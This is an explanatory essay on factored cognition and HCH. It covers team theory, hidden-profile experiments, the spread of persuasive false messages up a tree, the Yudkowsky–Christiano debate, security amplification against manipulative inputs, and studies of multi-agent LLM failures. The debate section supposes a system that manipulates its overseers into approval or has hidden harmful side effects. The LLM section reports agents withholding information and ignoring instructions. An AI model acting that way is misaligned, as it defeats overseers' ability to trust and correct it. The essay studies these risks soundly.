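A team whose members share one goal might still use prices, even though it has no selfish members to restrain. For example, two colleagues share four hours of a statistician's time, and both want their joint project to go well. Successive hours are worth 10, 8, 6 and 4 points for the first colleague's part of the project, and 7, 2 and 1 for the second's. The manager knows none of these numbers. If she gives each colleague two hours, the project gains 27 points.

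Instead, she can name a price per hour and ask each colleague how many hours would be worth it. Nobody pays this price, which serves only to convey information. At 3 points an hour, the first colleague asks for four hours and the second for one, which is one hour too many in total. At 5 points, they ask for three and one. The project then gains 31 points, the most possible, and the manager never had to learn what each hour was worth.

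People in one shared house tried something similar early in the COVID-19 pandemic. They had been spending hours each week negotiating rules, such as whether someone could order a takeaway if they put it in the oven for 20 minutes, or walk with a friend if they stayed six feet apart. They replaced the rules with a charge of $1 per microcovid, a one-in-a-million chance of catching the disease. A housemate could then do something with a risk of 20 in a million by paying the house $20. They based the price on an estimate of what an infection would cost everyone in the house. One resident said the charge saved a great deal of negotiation, even though everybody trusted the others to report their risks honestly.

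The same resident described colleagues who name a price when a coworker asks them to work late or move desks. Sometimes the price is surprisingly high, and the coworker learns that the request would be a burden they had not known about. According to the resident, this happens because people find it hard to know how much something matters to somebody else, even when they share the same goals.

These are good examples of prices saving effort among honest people, but honest people can still want different things. One housemate may badly want to see friends while another mainly fears infection, so they still have something to bargain over. A reader of a discussion about such charges pointed out that people who work from home would pay little and receive part of the money, which could lead them to overestimate the danger. People who go out to work have a reason to underestimate it.

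A price on risk will also be wrong if the estimate behind it is wrong. One house set a limit on risk instead of a charge, and a resident later thought it plausible that they had overestimated the danger at first and then failed to check.

The person who had made the economic argument agreed that prices can help people who share a goal, but said pricing works worse when interests conflict, because each person can gain by misstating their costs, as the carpenter and the customer did. He also doubted that hidden costs would much hinder HCH, where labour is free and members could use as much of it as they liked to find out what a decision would cost a colleague. He asked why shared aims and unlimited free labour would not be enough.

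### One goal and divided information

The sceptic thought economics had a gap. Economists explain prices by assuming that people have different goals, but prices seem useful even to people who share a goal.

In their 1972 book *Economic Theory of Teams*, the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner set out a mathematical theory of teams, which they define as groups whose members want the same thing but have different information. The theory concerns how well such a group can do, depending on who knows what and who tells whom.

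A small example shows how much a team can lose without any conflict. Two members each see a sign that is equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the signs are independent. The first member sees *x* and chooses a number *a*. The second sees *y* and chooses a number *b*. Both want to make the loss

(*a* + *b* − *xy*)²

as small as possible, so their two numbers should add up to the product of the signs.

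Without communication, neither sign is any use. If the first member sees +1, the product is still equally likely to be +1 or −1, because it depends on a sign that only the second member can see. The second member is in the same position. Whatever rules they follow for choosing *a* and *b*, their average loss is

1 + E[(*a* + *b*)²],

where E means the average over all combinations of signs. The terms that would link *a* and *b* to the product average out to zero, because *a* does not depend on *y* and *b* does not depend on *x*. The members can do no better than to choose 0 each time, for an average loss of 1. They would do equally well blindfolded.

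A single message solves the problem. If the first member reports *x* and chooses 0, the second can choose *xy*, and the loss is always 0. If the target were the sum *x* + *y* instead of the product, the members would not need the message, because each could choose the sign they saw. So whether wanting the same thing is enough depends partly on how the pieces of the task combine.

Larger teams can have the same difficulty. Suppose ten members each see one sign, plus or minus, and report it to a coordinator, who has to work out the product of all ten. If one report is missing, the other nine don't help. If every report arrives but each is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, the product is wrong about 9% of the time. A coordinator who later learns that the product was wrong still has little idea which member made the mistake. This is the sceptic's credit assignment problem, and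 it arises here even though no member wants credit.

Both sides of the dispute seem to have overstated their case. The loss in this example does not come from conflicting interests, so removing conflict can't always remove inefficiency. But economists have not ignored the problem. The sceptic may still be right about prices. When somebody told him that Austrian school economists had long described prices as a way to work out what things should cost across a whole economy, he agreed, but said he knew of no mathematics proving that a group with one goal would end up using such prices internally.

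The example also partly answers the question about free labour. One message is enough because both members know the formula and can agree beforehand on what to report. If the first member sees a thousand signs, and neither member knows which of them belongs in the formula, the first has to report them all. Unlimited labour would make this possible, but somebody would still have to know what to do with the reports. The readers of the novel are in a similar position, except that their facts do not come as a numbered list.

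### Facts that only one member knows

Psychologists have used a puzzle called a hidden profile to test how well people decide what to report. The experimenter divides the facts among the members so that each person's share favours one option, while all the facts together favour another.

For example, suppose three people have to choose between two candidates for a job. Candidate A has six merits and candidate B has four, all equally important. All three people know B's four merits, but each knows only two of A's, and no two people know the same ones:

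| | Merits of A | Merits of B |
|---|---|---|
| Each member knows | 2 | 4 |
| The group knows | 6 | 4 |

Each member prefers B before they talk. If they vote then, B wins unanimously, as it would in a larger group with the facts divided the same way. They can find out that A is better only by telling each other what they know.

Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced this method in 1985, in an experiment where groups of students chose among fictional candidates for student president. Most groups chose the best candidate when every member had all the facts, but they usually missed that candidate when the facts in the candidate's favour were scattered among the members. Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined the results of many such experiments in a 2012 meta-analysis. They found that groups talked more about what everyone knew than about what only one person knew, and that groups with scattered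 information chose the best option much less often than groups in which everyone had full information.

Nobody has to want the wrong candidate for this to happen. If each person mentions any given fact with probability *p*, a fact that *n* people know comes up with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is 30%, each of B's merits has a 66% chance of coming up, because three people could mention it. Each of A's merits has only a 30% chance. The group therefore hears, on average, about 2.6 of B's merits and 1.8 of A's, although A has more merits.

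At the end of the conversation, each member knows their own two facts about A, plus any of the other four that the others mentioned. That makes 3.2 on average, still fewer than the four they know about B. Members will typically change their minds only if people mention more than half of the facts that only one of them knows. A larger group makes the imbalance worse, since a fact that six people know has an 88% chance of coming up, while a fact that only one person knows still has a 30% chance.

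These experiments are better evidence than memories of start-ups, because the researchers gave each group a single aim and knew the right answer. The experiments don't remove every private motive. A student may want to seem sensible or avoid disagreeing with the others, and mentioning something everyone already accepts is a safe way to take part. But the calculation produces the same bias without assuming any such motive.

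Researchers have found that groups tend to do better when members know who has special information about which option. Groups also tend to do better when members start with different preferences, probably because they then have a reason to ask why they disagree. Hearing everyone's preferences at the start can do harm, since people may stop looking for facts once they seem to agree.

A decomposed team can build some of these remedies into its instructions. Its members do not talk to each other, so nobody competes for a turn to speak. If the coordinator asks three helpers which candidate is better, all three will answer B, but if it asks them to list every fact they have, the lists will together contain six merits of A and four of B, making A the easy choice. This works because the lists are short and everyone can recognise a merit. A helper with a long document again has to choose what to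 report.

It is hard to say how often teams face problems like these. Experimenters build hidden profiles so that members start out wrong. These tasks are useful for studying how groups share information but a poor guide to how often groups fail in general. Almaatouq, Griffiths and colleagues point out in *Beyond Playing 20 Questions with Nature* that the wider research, a century of experiments on groups and individuals, has produced conflicting results. In some experiments, people working together did better than the same number working separately, because they divided the effort, shared good solutions or corrected each other's errors. In others, the group did worse than its members.

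Almaatouq and colleagues blame this partly on how researchers design experiments. Each study fixes one task, one set of incentives, one time limit and one kind of participant, usually to test a single idea. Other researchers make different choices, so when results differ, nobody can tell which choice was responsible, even by reviewing the studies later. Almaatouq and colleagues propose mapping out the possible experiments in advance and sampling from the whole range. To test the dispute between the sceptic and his opponent directly, researchers could study decomposed teams in a single experiment, varying how closely members' interests match and how much each member knows while keeping the tasks the same.

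Shared values should reduce two of the causes of failure that earlier studies identified, personal conflict and social loafing, in which people make less effort because others will do the work. But some groups fail because their members agree too readily, and a team whose members all want the same thing may be more likely to fail this way.

### Messages that spread because they persuade

Reports in a large tree pass through many people, each of whom decides what to send up. Suppose a helper far down ignores the assigned question and instead argues compellingly that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. The person one level up finds the message alarming and passes it on, and others do the same until it reaches the top.

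The sceptic uses this case to argue that good intentions will not protect HCH. The messages that reach the top are the ones people feel they must pass on, whether or not they are true. Similarly, if a firm's managers give more money to the departments that make the most alarming cases, those departments will grow, even if everyone in them is sincere.

Some invented numbers show how quickly this could happen. Suppose each person has ten helpers, and one in 10,000 of the people at the bottom produces a gripping but false message. Anyone who receives such a message from at least one helper passes it on with probability *r*. If *s* is the chance that a person at one level sends it up, the chance at the next level is

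*r* (1 − (1 − *s*)¹⁰),

as long as the helpers err independently. While *s* is small, this is roughly 10*rs*. If people pass on half of the gripping messages they receive, the chance grows about fivefold at each level. It reaches 1% after three levels, 23% after five and 46% after six.

If people pass on only 5% of these gripping messages, the chance halves at every level, and after six levels it is about one in 640,000. Because each person has ten helpers, the chance shrinks only if people pass on fewer than 10% of the messages. In the same way, an epidemic dies out when each patient infects fewer than one other person on average. If each person had 100 helpers, people would have to stop more than 99% of the messages for the chance to shrink.

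Being harder to persuade would not be enough, because the team also has to pass on surprising messages that are true and important. If people pass on just 5% of all surprising messages, a true one that only one helper has found will get through six levels about once in 64 million attempts. Members have to tell true messages from false ones, and someone who sees only a small piece of the task may not be able to.

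A large tree also carries more messages. If its members keep passing upward whichever message persuades them most, the one that reaches the top may be the most persuasive of millions. The small distortions that people introduce by reflex make such messages more persuasive, because an argument usually sounds stronger when the evidence against it is left out.

This is a plausible way for a well-meaning team to fail, but nobody has measured how often it happens. The sceptic himself was unsure whether it would defeat a team that knew about the danger and watched for it. He was more hopeful about a team that could test its answers with real experiments, since a test can reject a false claim however persuasive it is. The researcher who had forecast the difficulty of Ought's relays agreed that persuasive messages could become a major problem. But he knew of no strong evidence from real organisations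 that this alone makes teams not worth having. (He also expects identical members to have less office politics.)

### Do well-meaning parts make a well-meaning whole?

Even a team that passes on every message correctly could do something that none of its members would want. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a system made of aligned parts is not necessarily aligned. He imagines training moral people to operate the parts of a Turing machine, a simple device that can run any program by reading and writing symbols according to fixed rules. If the program designs a weapon, the operators' morals do not affect the design.

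The operators' kindness would not help much even if they could break the rules and write a different symbol whenever it seemed right. An operator who does not know what the program is for can't tell whether changing a symbol would prevent harm or cause it. The novice on the ship had a quartermaster to correct him, but an operator of the Turing machine has nobody like that.

Yudkowsky raised this in response to a system Christiano had described to him, in which people who each live for a single day send work to one another by phone number, and nobody has any idea of the overall picture. He wants Christiano to name a narrower assumption that is true and would make the whole system safe, since "the parts are aligned" is not enough. He does not claim that every such system must go wrong.

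In his replies, Christiano agrees that good parts do not guarantee a good whole, but says his argument does not depend on such a guarantee. He thinks a system becomes misaligned only if something in the process pushes it towards bad outcomes, for example by searching hard for whatever scores well on a flawed measure. He plans to start with weak agents that do no harmful searching of this kind, combine them in a way that makes them more capable without introducing any, and repeat.

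This is a reasonable answer to the Turing machine example, because somebody has to choose the program that the operators run, and following rules does not by itself produce a program that designs weapons. If the members develop their own procedures and nothing favours harmful ones, they have no particular reason to end up with a weapon.

However, the answer depends on keeping harmful pressures out, which Christiano has described as a goal, not something he has achieved. When a critic accused him of claiming that no such pressure exists, he listed several possible sources. Members may deliberately use powerful methods that they can't fully control, in order to keep up with competitors. Persuasive messages may spread among them. Some members may pursue harmful aims, either at random or in unusual situations. The critic objected that even ordinary people often fail to act in the interests of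 those they work for. Christiano replied that ordinary people are a poor comparison because they bring many aims of their own to a job.

Yudkowsky gives an example of how the team's own work could create such a pressure. A very large group of simple agents might in effect search for whatever its members approve of most. If the search becomes much cleverer than the members, he expects it to find ways to manipulate them into approving. Christiano accepts that aligned agents could carry out a harmful search like this, and says they would then face the same problem they started with.

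It is also hard to make sure that the members share the right values to begin with. It is easier to check that something does what you want than to check that it does nothing else. Yudkowsky gives the example of a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. Running it shows whether it solves the puzzle, but not whether it also makes the computer's memory send out hidden phone signals. Similarly, a coordinator can check that a member's answer is useful without noticing that it also serves some other purpose.

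He thinks exact copies of a trustworthy person would avoid this problem, because they would do only what that person would do. A copy that differed only in being very slightly less intelligent would probably be safe too. But a copy that merely seems human to its testers could have any harmful feature they can't detect. He also thinks exact imitation would be very hard, perhaps harder than building a system that outperforms the person.

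Christiano agrees that perfect imitation would solve the problem, but he does not think it is feasible and does not rely on it. He would instead have a more capable overseer check each agent's actions for harmful side effects, with some insight into how the agent reached its decisions. Researchers would also look for situations in which the agent is especially likely to behave badly. He calls both problems hard, and the plan also assumes that amplification works. The overseer would be a team of agents from an earlier round, so that team must be reliable before it can check whether the next one shares its values.

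## Would a far larger team of identical members do better?

Ought's longest relay had 41 players. The teams in Christiano's proposals would be far larger, and every member would be a copy of the same person or model. If each member may ask two sub-questions, 100 rounds of amplification approximate a team of 2¹⁰⁰ members, or about 10³⁰. The researcher who forecast the relays' difficulties thinks such a team could succeed where ordinary organisations fail. The sceptic of factored cognition rejects most of his reasons but accepts one.

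### Politics, protocols and size

The researcher expects less office politics among identical members, even if they keep ordinary human desires. Ideally, each member would be a model that works at about a human level and tries only to do the task it is given. He thinks producing that model is the hard part and treats it as a separate problem. The sceptic replies that these proposals generally build their teams from imitations of people, which would have people's faults.

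A team of copies also has to work out its protocol, an agreed way of dividing and checking the work, only once. If learning a good protocol takes a month, a firm with 10,000 employees needs over 800 years of labour to teach it to everyone. One model could learn it in a month, and every copy would then know it. The sceptic accepts this argument, but says that if the case for HCH depends on it, the proposals should make it central and testing it on people should be a high priority. He knew of no such tests apart from some of Ought's work. The human evidence on this point is thin, since most relay players and crowd workers had little time to practise.

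The researcher's argument from size is weaker. He says a team of 2¹⁰⁰ members could use strategies that no human bureaucracy can. The sceptic answers that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and he sees no reason why enormous ones would be different. The researcher agrees that size is a reason for optimism only if each larger team does at least slightly better than the one before. For example, if each of 100 rounds of growth improved the team's work by 1%, the last team would be 2.7 times as good as the first, but if each round made the work 1% worse, the last team would be only 37% as good. Whether one round helps or harms therefore matters more than the team's final size, and experimenters can study one round with a small team.

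Each also tried to picture a team of his own copies. The researcher thought his would do much better than he could alone, once they had time to learn a protocol and adapt it. The sceptic expected most of his copies to refuse politely, although he thought a small team of them would do better than he could alone. He suspects that most people expect a society of their own copies to avoid the failings of real institutions, and that most of the people who expect this are wrong.

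A very large team might at least avoid depending on how one coordinator first divides the question. One supporter of HCH would pass the question on unchanged to many groups, some trying different approaches and others criticising or condensing the results. The sceptic objects that the question can go wrong before anyone divides it, because whoever asked it had to put the problem into words. In software firms, programmers may build the wrong thing even when a manager has explained the whole project in detail. People who watch the team will not notice a missing question unless they already know that someone should have asked it. The supporter was less confident about amplification than about ideal HCH, since a real system would not have the resources for such elaborate arrangements.

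### Who works out how to divide the questions?

The readings of HCH that William Saunders set apart differ in how much thought goes into the division before the work begins:

- In the "Mechanical Turk" reading, Bob takes small jobs online. He reads a question in ordinary language, thinks briefly, sends sub-questions to other workers and combines their answers. The reason to trust the system is that Bob means well and thinks like a human being.
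- In the "Lookup Table" reading, a team of AI safety researchers lists 100 million possible questions. For each one they write down the sub-questions to ask and a simple program that combines the answers. No person takes part while the system runs, so trust depends on the researchers' expertise, proofs and tests.
- In the "Overseer's Manual" reading, the researchers write a manual on dividing questions, and Bob studies it and follows it. He stands in for a table too large to write out, much as a translator can handle any ten-word sentence although nobody could list them all.

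Saunders considers the Mechanical Turk reading incomplete, because well-meaning workers could still hand control to an unsafe process by accident. The manual gives researchers a chance to prevent this. One reader objected that the manual also gives up part of the approach's appeal, that human common sense would cope with unforeseen problems. Saunders partly agreed, but noted that a person with a manual can still understand a misspelt question that a table could not handle.

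Most of the experiments on paid crowds are relevant to the Mechanical Turk reading. The closest human example of the Overseer's Manual is probably Prony's office, but his planners already knew a method that worked for every entry. Someone writing a manual for open-ended questions would not have such a method.

### How much should a helper see?

Saunders also distinguishes two kinds of oversight. With high-bandwidth oversight, a helper can read whatever fits into a set time, between 15 minutes and a day, and can take any request in ordinary language. With low-bandwidth oversight, a helper may see only inputs from a limited set, and passes longer material along as pointers without opening it.

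The restriction defends against what Christiano calls an attack, a series of messages that makes a well-meaning helper stop cooperating, such as a clever but misleading argument or blackmail. Voting gives no protection when every copy reads the same argument, and in a high-bandwidth team a helper misled by it can pass it on.

Christiano estimates in *Universality and security amplification* that a tester who generates a question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, would produce about 200,000 a year, and ten testers two million. He suspects that testers who look for harmful questions would find them at least 10 to 1,000 times as often as by random sampling, which would make it feasible to check the equivalent of 100 million random questions. He would feel fairly safe assuming that a set of 10⁸ questions contains no attack, but unsafe assuming this of 10³⁰. Saunders calculates that a set of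 10⁸ inputs corresponds to about ten words of typical English, and a set of 10³⁰ to about 38.

The larger figure is also roughly the number of members in the team of 2¹⁰⁰. If every member read a different question, the number of questions would be about as large as the one Christiano considers unsafe. If the members could see only 10⁸ different questions, each question would come up about 10²² times on average.

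### Security amplification

Christiano would make a team harder to mislead than any one of its members by breaking each input into pieces too simple to contain an attack. Suppose a helper fails whenever he reads the words "not playing solitaire". The team could give each word to a different helper. Another helper could work only with the fact that the sentence denies something about somebody. Together they could process the sentence without anyone reading the whole phrase.

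The general argument compares the complexity of the simplest attack on one member, *k*ₐ, with the complexity of questions too simple to divide further, *k*₀. If *k*₀ is below *k*ₐ, the team can keep dividing a dangerous question until every piece is safe. An attack on the team then has to be more complex than an attack on one member, and a team made of such teams is even harder to attack.

Christiano's provisional measure starts from the probability μ(*Q*) that someone who picks questions at random, by various sensible methods, would pick *Q*. The complexity is

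*k*(*Q*) = −log μ(*Q*),

so a question that people would rarely think of counts as complex. Half the time, this person picks a random larger question and then takes one of its *N* sub-questions. The probability of picking a sub-question *Q*′ is therefore at least

Σ μ(*Q*ᵢ) / 2*N*,

where the sum covers every larger question *Q*ᵢ that could lead to *Q*′. It follows that *Q*′ is simpler than the question it came from if that question makes up less than 1/(2*N*) of the sum. With 16 sub-questions per question, a helper who sees one piece must have less than a 1 in 32 chance of guessing the larger question. For example, a helper asked when some event happened should not be able to tell whether the larger question concerns the Great Depression or the Spanish flu.

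A helper who cannot guess the purpose of a piece of the task is harder to mislead, but also less likely to notice that the piece makes no sense. Ships' crews were reliable for nearly the opposite reason. The quartermaster caught the novice's mistake because he knew why the captain wanted the answer.

The team also loses any skill that works only on whole tasks. Christiano accepts that after enough rounds it might know no French and could only suggest a dictionary. He calls the result an "impoverished overseer", able to answer only the billion most common questions. He hopes that enough such members could still reason about anything and consult outside experts for the skills they had lost. In *Towards formalizing universality*, he writes that the prospects of amplification seem to depend on whether large enough teams of humans can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning.

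Christiano has played three rounds of a game that gives him some confidence. Two debaters argue about what a picture shows, in front of a judge who cannot see it. One says it shows a cat because it has pointed ears, then that two lines forming the left ear meet at 60 degrees. The claims get narrower until the debaters disagree about a single pixel, which the judge may look at. Christiano thinks the honest debater can win quite easily. But both debaters see the whole picture, so the game is better evidence that people can check a description in pieces than that they can produce one that way.

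A task can be unsafe even when each piece of it looks safe. A team might ask "What does the user want?" and then "What behaviour is best according to those values?" Each question looks harmless, but the team would be pursuing a rough description of the user's wishes, including its mistakes. Christiano concludes that people who divide the work need to know which divisions are dangerous, and that being sensible is not enough. He later added that meta-execution, his method of working on unopened pieces, can't work on its own, though he still found the basic approach plausible.

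Saunders warns against finding the plan convincing because high-bandwidth helpers seem capable and then counting Christiano's optimism as further support, since that optimism concerned low-bandwidth helpers. The human experiments are closer to the high-bandwidth version. If people who can read freely cannot divide a task, people who see ten words at a time will not manage it either, but success with free reading is little evidence that the restricted version would work.

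### How teams of language models fail

Researchers can now run teams made up of copies of a language model. A typical system gives several copies different roles, such as planner and programmer, and lets them exchange messages.

For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1,600 records from seven multi-agent systems. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3, and the tasks included programming and mathematics. The researchers studied 150 records closely and identified 14 kinds of failure, which they grouped into faults of system design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of results. The systems failed on 41% to 87% of tasks, according to Meiklejohn's summary in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (2026).

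*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) repeats a breakdown of failures in which misalignment between agents made up 32.3% of the total. Agents failed to ask for clarification in 6.8% of cases and withheld information in 0.8%. Many failures would be odd in a person, such as repeating steps already done (15.7% of cases) and ignoring the task's instructions (11.8%).

These percentages depend heavily on which systems researchers study. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) examined 50 randomly chosen failures and found that 39 fit none of the 14 kinds. *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) attributes 34% of one programming system's failures to dividing the task badly, but none of the failures in two other systems.

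Most of the systems in Cemri and colleagues' collection also let their agents share a workspace, which a decomposed team does not have. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) looks at agents that each keep a private context. Repeated steps and lost conversation histories, as Cemri and colleagues define them, do not arise in these teams, but failing to ask for clarification and distorting the task when handing it on become more serious problems. An agent may also never find out that another has the ability it needs.

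A low success rate alone is not evidence against dividing the work. *MASIF* (2026) lists a web-browsing system built on GPT-4o-mini that succeeded in 71 of 680 attempts, but one copy of the model working alone might have done no better.

### One copy against several

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, made this comparison with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They ran 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, and gave single agents and teams equal computing budgets. In an independent team, the agents never communicate and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them. A centralised team has a coordinator who assigns the work and checks it, while the members of a decentralised team all talk to each other. A hybrid team has a coordinator and some direct conversation.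 The table gives the average change in success compared with a single agent:

| Task | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% | +74% | +73% |
| Office tasks | −11% | −1% | +6% | −1% |
| Fixing software | −15% | −3% | −5% | −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −70% | −50% | −42% | −39% |

Financial analysis divides well because one agent can read company filings while another follows regulatory news. In the Minecraft task, a single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the object in three turns. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Across all six sets of tasks, the average effect of using a team was close to zero, and teams tended to do worse when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time.

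Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams only 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, not the number of wrong results. On average, independent teams succeeded in 37% of tasks and single agents in 47%, so the teams failed only about 1.2 times as often. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for other measures of coordination, the amplification figure no longer predicted performance.

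Other experiments track how individual errors spread. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes planting a false statement in the first agent's instructions and counting how many agents adopted it. When the agents were arranged in a chain, each passed the statement to the next. *AgentAsk* (2025), based on 824 records, likewise found that one error could make a whole chain fail. Letting agents criticise each other does not always correct errors. In one forecasting case in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), criticism from the other agents suppressed a correct minority view.

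### What copies of a model show about people

Copies of a model have no careers or budgets to protect, yet their teams still lose information and pass on mistakes. This supports the sceptic's view that removing office politics would not be enough. It doesn't show how much harm politics does in human organisations. Model teams also fail in ways that human teams rarely would, such as repeating a finished step without noticing.

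Copies also share blind spots, so a group of different people might catch errors that a team of copies would miss. In that respect, these studies may make human teams look worse than they are. The main advantage of the studies is that experimenters can run the same task thousands of times and change only the structure of the team.

Kim and colleagues' comparison is stricter than amplification requires, because every message between agents used up part of a fixed budget, and amplification need not be efficient. Their teams also had at most four agents. Meyerson and colleagues used far more model calls, but on a puzzle with a known strategy.

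*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes Cemri and colleagues' conclusion that better models will not be enough, because even capable individuals can fail in a badly designed organisation. Meiklejohn reports that adding a check against the overall goal improved results by 15.6%, which suggests that better protocols help. People designed the protocols in these systems, and the copies had little chance to practise or revise them. So the argument the sceptic accepted, that a model could learn an elaborate protocol once and share it with every copy, still needs a direct test. Researchers could train one model for a long time on dividing and checking work, then compare a team of its copies with a team that had only read the instructions.
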